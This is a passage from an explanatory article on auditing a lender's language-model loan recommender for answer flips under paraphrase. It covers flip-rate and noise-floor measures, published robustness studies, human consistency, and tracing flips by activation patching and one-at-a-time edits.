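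The officers also have to agree that style is irrelevant. A lender might believe that a careless letter suggests a careless borrower. Kunievsky and Evans note that writing style in training text often correlates with other traits of the writer, so a model could learn a similar association. The stability claim makes sense only if the lending policy rules out style as a reason for refusal.

### Running and grading the letters

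The test should use the live system's instruction, model version and temperature. The lender's system runs at temperature 0, which makes the effect of wording easier to see. If a live system runs at a higher temperature, a test at 0 will miss randomness that applicants face. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

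Even so, the auditor should run each wording several times. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran an identical grading task at temperature 0 and got the same outcome label 96.7% of the time in one comparison and 93.3% in another. Kelly and colleagues used six runs per question. Extra runs are most useful for close decisions. At temperatures above 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant run-to-run variation for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly any near 0 or 1. The auditor should also run all the versions on the same day in a random order. If the originals ran on Monday and the paraphrases on Tuesday, an overnight model update could look like an effect of wording.

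Grading errors can make a model seem to change its answer when it hasn't. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 wordings of the instruction on school science questions. Under a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the wordings. When another language model read the full answers and graded them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the grading. They are right about average accuracy, but when their human annotators graded answers from six sets of questions, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some wordings and a wrong one under others.

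For the lender, the simplest solution is to have the model end with a field that contains only "approve" or "refuse", and to count anything else as a third answer. If a language model does the grading, the auditor must keep its instruction fixed too. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, rewording the grading instruction reduced kappa for the outcome labels to 0.68, compared with 0.91 or more for plain reruns.

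### Forty applications in five wordings

Suppose the auditor tests 40 applications, each in its original wording and four paraphrases. Two loan officers have agreed on the right recommendation for each application. The auditor runs every wording five times but uses only the first run for the main count, because an applicant gets only one run.

| Applications | Original | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
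| 26 | Right | All four right |
| 8 | Right | Three right, one wrong |
| 2 | Right | One right, three wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | All four right |
| 1 | Wrong | All four wrong |

Let a(i, j) be the answer to application i in wording j, where wording 0 is the original, and let r(i, j) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. For each application, Δ(i) is the average of r over the four paraphrases minus r(i, 0). The last column in the next table gives the results of the same formulas for five runs of the original letter, with the four reruns in place of the paraphrases.

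| Measure | Formula | Five wordings | Five identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Average of r(i, 0) | 90% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | Average of r(i, j) over all versions | 89% | 89% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of applications where a(i, 0) differs from the majority answer | 12.5% | 0% |
| Flip rate | Share of paraphrases where a(i, j) differs from a(i, 0) | 16.25% | 3.75% |
| Conflicting sets | Share of applications with at least two different answers | 32.5% | 10% |
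| Correct on any | Average of the highest r(i, j) for each application | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Correct on all | Average of the lowest r(i, j) for each application | 65% | 82.5% |
| Average instability | Average size of Δ(i), ignoring its sign | 16.25% | 3.75% |
| Worst-tail degradation | Average drop, −Δ(i), in the worst 10% of applications | 50% | 25% |

Average accuracy is one point below original accuracy, even though 13 of the 40 applicants could get a different recommendation by wording their letter differently. The flips nearly cancel out in the average because 14 turn a right recommendation into a wrong one and 12 do the opposite.

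The flip rate fits the lender's claim best because it gives the chance that a single paraphrase changes the answer. Faghih and colleagues instead use the term for how often the majority answer is wrong when the original answer was right, which here is 2 out of 36 cases, or 5.6%. An auditor has to say which definition a report uses.

The share of conflicting sets means little unless the auditor also states the number of wordings. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the answer, four paraphrases would produce a conflict in about 19% of applications, and twenty would produce one in about 64%.

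"Correct on any" needs even more care. Faghih and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model has knowledge it doesn't always retrieve, because a guess at an open question is seldom right. But with only two possible answers, tossing a coin for each of five wordings would get at least one right about 97% of the time, so the lender's 97.5% is not reassuring.

Two similar measures apply to repeated runs. If a model gets c of n runs right, Kelly and colleagues calculate

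pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and the second is the chance that all of them are. For a model that is right in five of six runs, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is only 33%. To cover a family of four related questions, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four pass^4 values, so a model with 33% on each would score about 1%. A programmer who can test several answers and keep the one that works may care about pass@k. An applicant cannot do that, so pass^k is more informative for the lender.

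Average instability and worst-tail degradation come from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which put meaningless text in front of questions instead of rewording them. In the lender's test, average instability equals the flip rate because there are only two answers and the main count uses one run of each wording. With repeated runs, it can also detect smaller shifts, such as a drop from 90% right to 70%. Worst-tail degradation measures how far accuracy falls for the worst-affected applicants. For the lender's worst four, the average fall is 50 percentage points.

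The auditor can find the application that got the wrong answer in all five wordings only by comparing the model's answers with the loan officers' judgement, because none of the measures of change would single it out. To check that the model responds to facts at all, the auditor should also raise the debts in some letters above the policy's limit and confirm that approvals become refusals. Kunievsky and Evans build this idea into their measure, which splits the variation in a model's answers into a part due to what people are asking for, a part due to how they word it, and a remainder that persists when the wording stays the same. A good model has a large first part and a small second one.

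### Subtracting the noise floor

When the auditor ran the original letters five times, 4 of the 40 applications got conflicting answers, and 6 of the 160 reruns differed from the first run. This gives a noise floor of 3.75% for the flip rate. Subtracting it from 16.25% leaves 12.5 percentage points, far above the limit of 2. The lender fails. (If the result were close to the limit, 40 applications would be far too few to decide.)

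The subtraction estimates how many flips are due to wording but not which ones. To identify them, the auditor checks the other four runs of each paraphrase that flipped. Suppose 19 of the 26 paraphrases produce the changed answer in every run, while the other seven produce it only in some runs. The auditor can then focus on the 19 when looking for causes.

Each measure needs its own noise floor. Average instability ignores the sign of each change, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If a model is right half the time on some question, two batches of 20 runs will differ by about 0.13 on average even when nothing has changed. Worst-tail degradation is also inflated because it selects the cases that look worst, and some of those look bad only by chance. In the lender's test, identical runs alone produce a value of 25% on this measure.

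Zhang and colleagues estimate these floors by *bootstrapping*. They run each unmodified question 20 times, draw artificial "before" and "after" groups from those runs, and calculate the measure as if the groups were different. They repeat this many times and subtract the average from the observed result. They also check the worst tail by using one set of runs to pick the worst cases and another to measure how bad they are.

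Subtracting the noise floor can also hide a real effect. In the car letter, rewording lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.55 to 0.48. At temperature 1, two runs of the original disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, and a run of the original disagrees with a run of the paraphrase with probability 0.55 × 0.52 + 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.502. The difference is less than one percentage point, although at temperature 0 the same rewording flips the answer every time. In general, if the probabilities of approval are p and q, and the auditor subtracts the average noise floor of the two wordings, the remainder is (p − q)², which is tiny for small shifts. At high temperatures, it is therefore better to run each wording many times and compare the approval rates directly.

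### Reading the flips before reporting them

The auditor should then read the pairs that flipped. Suppose two paraphrases changed "my hours may be cut" to "my hours will be cut", and the software misread one recommendation. After the auditor removes the two faulty paraphrases and corrects the misread recommendation, 23 of 158 paraphrases flip, or 14.6%, so the lender still fails the test.

However, checking only the flips favours the lender, because faulty paraphrases that did not flip stay in the total and lower the flip rate. A fairer method is to mix the flips with other pairs and have somebody judge them without seeing the recommendations. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* hid the recommendations from its two outside models, then recalculated the results using only the rewrites that neither had flagged. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate stayed at 94% of its earlier level, though it should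 have fallen sharply if changed facts had caused most of the disagreement.

The final report should list every application with its wordings, the kind of rewording, the results of the meaning checks and the answer from each run. The lender can then dispute individual cases, and another auditor can recalculate the rates under different rules.

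## How often current models change their answers

The lender's 16.25% flip rate is invented. In tests of real models, the share of questions whose answers change ranges from under 1% to almost 50%, depending on the model, the questions and what the researchers count as a change. Average scores usually move much less, because some answers get worse while others get better.

### Steady scores, changing answers

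Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from two tests of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics, GSM8K and MATH-500. They gave the reworded questions to 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, two Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. All 13 are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Rewording mostly changed accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were much less stable. The table uses two measures from the lender's test: the mismatch rate, which is how often the original answer differs from the majority answer, and the share of conflicting sets.

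| Model | Test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority answer | Mismatch rate | Conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | GSM8K | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | MATH-500 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
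| Qwen-3 0.6B | GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B was equally accurate whether scored on its original answers or its majority answers, although the two differed on 23.1% of questions. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had the highest figures in the study, 23.3% and 47.6%, but lenders should not use it. GPT-4.1 is a fairer guide. It solved 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording but gave conflicting answers to 15% of all the problems.

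These figures include changes between a wrong answer and no answer, because the two factual tests label declined answers separately from wrong ones. Qwen-3 0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA in the original wording and across the paraphrases, but its mismatch rate there was 9.1%, so practically all of its changes were of this kind. A loan model that sometimes returns no decision would be less worrying than one that switches between approval and refusal, because a person could take over the undecided cases.

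Other researchers have found larger falls in average accuracy. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, on five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6.

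A fall of 7.7 points means that at least 7.7% of the answers went from right to wrong. But some of the synonyms made the questions worse. One question was about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose theory is known as the "hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the correct option was "Ladder of necessities", which could confuse a student who knew the theory. Part of the 7.7-point fall therefore probably comes from damaged questions, and the 1.6 points may be closer to the effect of careful rewording on an average.

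### Text that should not matter

Loan letters contain plenty of material with no bearing on the decision. *The Illusion of Robustness* studied an extreme version of this by putting 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question. It used up to 500 questions from each of four tests. The eight models included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

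GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests. But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted by 4.9 points on average, after subtracting the noise floor. For the worst-affected tenth of those questions, the chance fell by 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points of average accuracy on GPQA from the meaningless text, but it also had the largest average shift per question, 13.6 points. An auditor should worry about that gain too, since nothing in the text could have helped the model answer correctly.

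The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The authors also listed the tenth of questions that each model lost most on. Two such lists shared 9% of their combined entries, compared with about 5% expected by chance. If the lender switches vendors, a list of letters that confused the old model will be little help in finding the new model's weak spots.

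The model's own uncertainty is a better clue. Questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others, before anyone added text, tended to shift more. The correlation was 0.66 at first but only 0.21 when the authors measured uncertainty and change on separate runs, and uncertainty didn't predict whether an answer would improve or get worse. The lender's auditor can still use it to decide which letters to test most heavily. The car letter, with 0.55 on "approve", would be near the top of the list.

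Just ten added tokens caused noticeable shifts, as did ordinary web pages and earlier questions from the same test, so the effect isn't limited to inputs a bank would never receive, such as 10,000 tokens of gibberish. These tests added text rather than paraphrasing the question, so the figures don't estimate the lender's flip rate. But because the question itself never changed, they make it less likely that clumsy paraphrases fully explain unstable answers.

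### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* provides the best evidence on the newest models. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 136 groups of four related questions. The top five (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon) answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 runs in total, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

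Small failure rates add up quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting one question right four times in a row. If failures on the four questions in a group were unrelated, its chance of getting all of them right would be

0.938⁴ = 0.774

or 77.4%. If it always failed or passed the four together, the figure would stay at 93.8%. The observed 80.5% is much closer to the first case, so failing one question says little about whether the model will fail its near neighbours. An auditor who tests a single wording of each letter could easily miss the wording that fails.

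The published scores also show how often answers change when the question isn't reworded. The chance of a mixed result is the chance that at least one of four runs is right minus the chance that all four are. This is 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model. A lender that chooses a small model to save money therefore shouldn't rely on results from a large one.

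These figures can't serve as general flip rates. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries, so the set is harder for models than everyday questions are. The four questions in a group also aren't strict paraphrases, since the names, the picture and the right answer may differ. And 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Text-only groups are more relevant to loan letters, and on those the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-run measure. A single applicant gets only one run, so the 16-run score matters most to organisations that chain many model calls together.

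Kelly and colleagues also found that different models often failed the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused almost no failures. The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the correlation of 0.00 in *The Illusion of Robustness*. Some questions may be hard for every model, even if an irrelevant change affects each model differently. The way Kelly and colleagues selected their questions would also favour shared failures.

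### Medical and legal questions

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models on reworded medical exam questions. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original question and from a version with different vocabulary, but chose fluid in the lungs when the sentence structure changed.

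Alkaeed concludes that models mostly withstand synonyms but often fail when sentence structure changes. Kostić and colleagues found the reverse, with synonyms causing most of the problems. Neither result is fully reliable. Alkaeed's method, for example, replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The lender's auditor should therefore test both kinds of rewording. The models Alkaeed tested are also old, and two, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, predate ChatGPT. The study gives good reason to doubt that specialised medical training makes a model stable, but provides little evidence about current systems.

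A more recent paper, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on multiple-choice pathology questions about microscope slides of tissue. The models were SlideChat, which is specialised for this task, two general models that can read images, and a text-only version of Qwen3. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. SlideChat was the most stable of the four, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only a framing sentence varied.

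In a separate test, SlideChat, the most stable model, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Showing it the wrong slide also made no detectable difference, so it was hardly using the slides. A loan model that ignored debts could look stable for the same reason, so the lender's test also needs letters with higher debts.

High accuracy on familiar wording can also be misleading. *RetiJev* (2026) describes a small model for grading eye disease that scored 99.6% on clinical notes written in the style of its training data, but 78.1% on notes paraphrased by a different language model. A much larger general model, with no special training for the task, fell only from 87.2% to 83.3%. Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured decisions instead of free text, went from 92.7% to 92.0%. Similarly, a loan model trained on one style of letter could outscore every competitor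 in its vendor's tests and still be the least accurate of them with real applicants.

Rephrasing seems to affect longer clinical answers less. Kostić and colleagues also tested models on 20 diagnostic cases with free-text answers, scored out of 50 for how well they followed medical guidelines. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 0.1. But each score combines many criteria, so it might barely change even if a model omitted one crucial warning.

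It is hard to say how much of this applies to law. Lunardi and colleagues list law among the 57 subjects of MMLU, but a law firm can't use an average over all 57 to estimate how often the answer to a client's question would change. The study of bank complaints is closer to legal work because the models judged whether customers deserved compensation, but that is still not the same as deciding a legal question.

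### When the average does not move

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) might seem to show that rewording is harmless. In the study, models chose between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object about to be damaged. In one example, rain starts to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. To check their main results, the researchers had another model reword the prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two further models accepted as equivalent.

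Li and colleagues ran these on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by −3.0, +2.1, −1.1 and −5.6 percentage points respectively. All four 95% confidence intervals included zero, so none of the changes was statistically significant.

This result could occur even if many answers flipped. As in the lender's test, flips in opposite directions can nearly cancel out, and Li and colleagues report only averages for the reworded prompts. Their intervals are also wide. Jev's runs from −22 to +10 points, partly because the 262 prompts come from only 34 basic scenarios.

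In their main experiment, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each made both choices on 35% to 38% of prompts when each prompt was run four times. All three ran at temperature 1, with little or no reasoning. A single changed answer after rewording would therefore be almost no evidence that the rewording had an effect. The study is still evidence against the idea that ordinary rewording consistently pushes these models towards one choice.

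Some wording pushes answers in one direction. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, put yes-or-no questions to several commercial and open models. Many of the models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question invited agreement. If the lender's model did the same, the effect would not cancel out across applicants, because people who wrote "I'm sure you'll agree that I can afford this" would have an advantage over people who just stated their income. The auditor can test for this by adding such phrases to otherwise identical letters and comparing the number of approvals.

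### How much is a grading error?

Hua and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025. They argued that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid grading. When they repeated one of their tests with a second language model as the grader, they got nearly the same results, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular grader.

But their human graders still found both right and wrong answers to 27% of the questions, averaged over six tests of 50 questions each. The share was 48% on GPQA, where the model was Gemma 2, which is small and old. GPT-4.1 mini gave both right and wrong answers to 32% of the questions on MATH and 12% on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues describe these results as showing minimal variation, which is a strange description of 48%, and even 12% would be far too much for the lender.

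Grading answers with a language model does not solve the problem either, because the grader may also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure this sensitivity rather than assume there is none.

The objection is weaker against the newer studies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and read the answers with one fixed program. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Grading errors probably explain many of the large swings in average accuracy that earlier papers reported, but they don't fully explain the flips. Grading errors should hardly matter for the lender, since its model has to end with "approve" or "refuse".

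### More reasoning and newer models

Most current models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues compared the settings, again requiring 16 correct runs out of 16:

| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% | 63.0% |
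| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% |

Some models gained a great deal and others almost nothing, and the gains were mostly in text and calculation. Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on images. This is encouraging for a lender, whose letters are text and numbers.

Reasoning also reduced the effect of irrelevant text. *The Illusion of Robustness* found that asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its average shift on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Even a little reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a lot, but going from medium to high effort brought no improvement on the worst-affected questions. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in repeated runs. MiniMax M3 gave the same answer in every run on 25% of prompts with reasoning disabled, and on 84% when it could adjust how much it reasoned.

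The lender and the auditor should therefore fix the effort setting in advance, along with the model version, instruction and temperature. If the lender lowers the effort setting after the audit to save money, the measured flip rate no longer applies.

Newer versions are often steadier too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the 16-run measure, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1. Irrelevant text affected GPT-5.5 less than GPT-5.4 on three of the four tests. However, higher accuracy doesn't always bring more stability. *The Illusion of Robustness* compared Qwen3.5-9B before and after the later stages of training. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 72.5% to 73.8%, while the average shift caused by irrelevant text grew from 3.7 to 6.3 points.

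Model size doesn't reliably predict consistency either. Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent on average, but Kostić and colleagues found no steady relationship across their 23 models. The weakest models may look robust because they have few right answers to lose. Llama 3.2 1B got 25.7% of the MMLU questions right, and synonyms lowered its score by less than one point. So the lender has some reason to hope that an upgrade will reduce its flip rate, but it cannot assume so.

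### Are people any more consistent?

The lender might reply that loan officers contradict themselves and each other, and that a model only needs to be better than they are. Some evidence supports this. Kelly and colleagues gave each original question to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools. On the 136 questions kept for the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 63% of questions. On the full set of 544 questions, 16 of the 18 models had more than a 63% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row.

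It is reasonable to compare four different people with one model run four times, even though they are not the same, because a letter at a bank may also go to any of several officers. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which helps the people, and chose them because earlier models had failed, which hurts the models.

Li and colleagues got the opposite result. Their four human raters all chose to save the object in all 285 original prompts, while the models often switched between runs. But reviewers had screened the scenarios beforehand for agreement about which side faced more damage, and had also said whether they would save the object first, so much of this unanimity came from how the scenarios were screened.

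Neither study tested whether the same person answers differently when a question is reworded, which the lender would need to know. The auditor could test this by giving loan officers 100 old applications and then, a month later, a mixture of exact copies and paraphrases of them. The rate at which officers changed their decisions on exact copies would be their noise floor, and the auditor could subtract it from the rate on paraphrases to estimate the effect of wording.

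Even if the officers turned out to be worse than the model, one officer's dislike of informal letters would affect only the applicants who get that officer, and a second officer might overrule it. A model with the same bias would apply it to every applicant, and a broker could find it by submitting many versions of a letter. The officers' results could justify a limit looser than 2 percentage points in a future claim. They would not change the result of this audit, because the lender claimed that its model met the limit, not that it was more consistent than its staff.

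## Finding and repairing the cause of an inconsistent answer

The lender's model failed the stability test, so the lender wants to know what causes the flips and how to stop them. An auditor can often find the words responsible by editing a letter one piece at a time and rerunning it, without looking inside the network. Repairs are less dependable. Those that researchers have measured help some models and not others, and a few make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. (All figures for the lender remain illustrative.)

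### Why a few words can tip the balance

Rewording one sentence of the car letter lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.55 to 0.48. A network computes scores and converts them into probabilities only at the end, so applicants are easier to compare using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For the car letter, the log-odds fall from 0.20 to −0.08, a shift of 0.28. For an applicant with an approval probability of 0.98, the same shift would lower the log-odds from 3.89 to 3.61, but the probability would fall only to 0.974 and the application would still be clearly approved.

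This doesn't explain why two letters with the same meaning get different scores in the first place. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the network as a mathematical function and ask how far its output can move when the wording changes. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations that two wordings produce at some layer, and let p be the probability of a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

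ln p(h₁) − ln p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast ln p changes with each activation. The size of the right-hand side cannot exceed the length of g times the length of h₁ − h₀, so this product is an approximate upper limit on the effect of rewording.

Suppose the gradient for the car letter has length 0.1 and the two sets of activations are 4 apart. Then ln p can move by at most about 0.4. It actually moved by only 0.14, because most of the difference between the activations lay in directions that hardly affect the answer. If the whole difference had been in those directions, the rewording would have hardly changed ln p. A flip is therefore possible when the limit is high, but not certain.

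Liu and Chu first found that an image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They found the opposite in language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two wordings of the same question grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose through the layers. They conclude that the models don't group prompts by meaning, and so have to learn each wording more or less separately.

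The comparison with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled all the classifier's activations to length 1, which makes any distance above 2 impossible. A distance of 70 can only come from unscaled activations, which usually get larger from layer to layer in a language model anyway. The Taylor approximation is also reliable only for small differences. All 11 models were small and fairly old, with at most 4 billion parameters.

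Liu and Chu also copied the activations from one wording into the model's run on another. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in ln p between wordings was 2.49, so one wording made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other did. Copying a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network cut the gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73, the last of which is a factor of about 2. This confirms that the activations carry the effect of the wording. But copying at the end of the network would necessarily remove the gap, so the steady decline is weak evidence of where the effect begins.

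They also found that typos usually moved the activations further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and that synonyms moved them least. In all but two of the models, the template around the question explained more of the variation in the answer's score than the question itself did. If that holds for larger models, the lender's auditor should vary the instruction as thoroughly as the letters.

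### Tracing the change through the layers

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tried to locate the effect more precisely. They asked four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements from 1 to 7, then rewrote the statements in six controlled ways. Two of these reversed the meaning, while the other four kept it, for example by turning "organizers should be able to request a certificate" into "it is the certificate that organizers should be able to request".

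In Gemma 3 4B, the rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved the answer by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points for repeated runs of the same text. (Some of that may be legitimate, since "it is the certificate that" can hint that organizers may request nothing else. Huang and colleagues concede that small changes of meaning may remain.)

They then used *activation patching*, a form of causal tracing. They ran the original statement through the model and saved its activations, then ran the rewritten statement and replaced one set of its activations with the saved ones. If the original answer came back, the difference in those activations was enough to change the answer. Replacing the full output of a middle or later layer, at the last position before the answer, worked best. Replacing only one component of the layer was much less effective. The pattern was similar for all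 the types of rewrite they traced, but only the two 4B models changed their answers often enough for them to trace rewrites that kept the meaning.

So by the later layers, the effect of the wording has reached the place where the network produces its answer. This is to be expected, because a layer's full output includes everything the network has computed so far at that position. Huang and colleagues say that they located places where an intervention can restore the answer, not the origin of the change. The lender's auditor lacks white-box access in any case, and would find it more useful to know which words in the letter flipped the answer.

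### Editing one thing at a time

An auditor can find those words with a series of counterfactual tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the procedure in a pipeline called CHIVE, partly in order to judge tools that read a model's internals. It works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Run the model 30 times on the same prompt.
2. **Screen.** Have another model (Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs) read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
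3. **Form a hypothesis** about what in the prompt causes the behaviour.
4. **Edit** that one thing and leave the rest alone.
5. **Resample.** Run the edited prompt another 30 times, apply the same yes-or-no question to each response, and compare the rates.
6. **Verify.** After 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to refute rival hypotheses, have a judge score how well they support the explanation.

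The yes-or-no question must stay the same throughout, because otherwise a change in the rate could come from the question rather than the edit. A thorough investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can usually name roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses, so most of the work is ruling out the wrong guesses.

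In the main example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down, and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma's explanation incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

The investigating model tested whether the parameter names caused the error, since `max` suggests an upper limit that the function doesn't have. It renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else. The error then appeared in 1 of 30 runs. If the names had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a billion times. Further edits narrowed the hypothesis, as the names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

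Renaming parameters cannot change what a function does, so this is a paraphrase in code. The experiment establishes that the names caused the error in this prompt, and renaming them would repair this one script. The experiment does not show how Gemma arrives at the wrong range internally, or that Gemma or any other model misreads other functions with the same parameter names.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results of the edits as facts, but not the explanations built on them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete.

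Some flips have no coherent cause that anyone can find. For example, the heroine of a generated story might become "Anna" instead of "Sarah" after minor changes to the prompt. Even among behaviours with a fairly concrete explanation, about one edit in ten failed to reproduce when another agent made the same change from a written description. Roughly another tenth had changed more than one thing. The researchers removed all of these from their main dataset and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. The published cases are therefore the ones that are easy to explain, and an auditor should expect to explain a smaller share of flips.

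In another of their cases, a model invented a file name because its instruction demanded a fixed format with "NO other text". Without that line, it reported that the file was missing. The lender's instruction also restricts the answer, allowing only "approve" or "refuse", so the auditor should test whether the decision flips for fewer letters when the model may answer "cannot decide".

### The car letter, edit by edit

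The original sentence in the car letter was, "I've been with the same firm six years and I've never missed a payment." The tidied version was, "I have worked for the same firm for six years and have never missed a payment." The two sentences differ in four ways, and the auditor has to test each difference separately.

Thirty runs per version would be far too few here. At temperature 1, it takes about 800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.55 and 0.48. The auditor therefore asks the vendor for the output probabilities. Suppose they look like this:

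| Version of the sentence | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 |
| "I've" becomes "I have" | 0.55 |
| "been with" becomes "worked for" | 0.49 |
| "six years" becomes "for six years" | 0.55 |
| Second "I" removed | 0.54 |
| All four changes | 0.48 |

Changing "been with" to "worked for" is enough by itself to reverse the decision, while the contractions make no difference. One hypothesis is that the model treats "worked for" as weaker evidence that the applicant still has the job. If so, adding "and I still work there" to the tidied letter should restore the approval, but adding an equally long remark about the weather should not. If both predictions hold, the auditor then makes the same swap in 200 other letters to test whether the effect extends beyond this one applicant.

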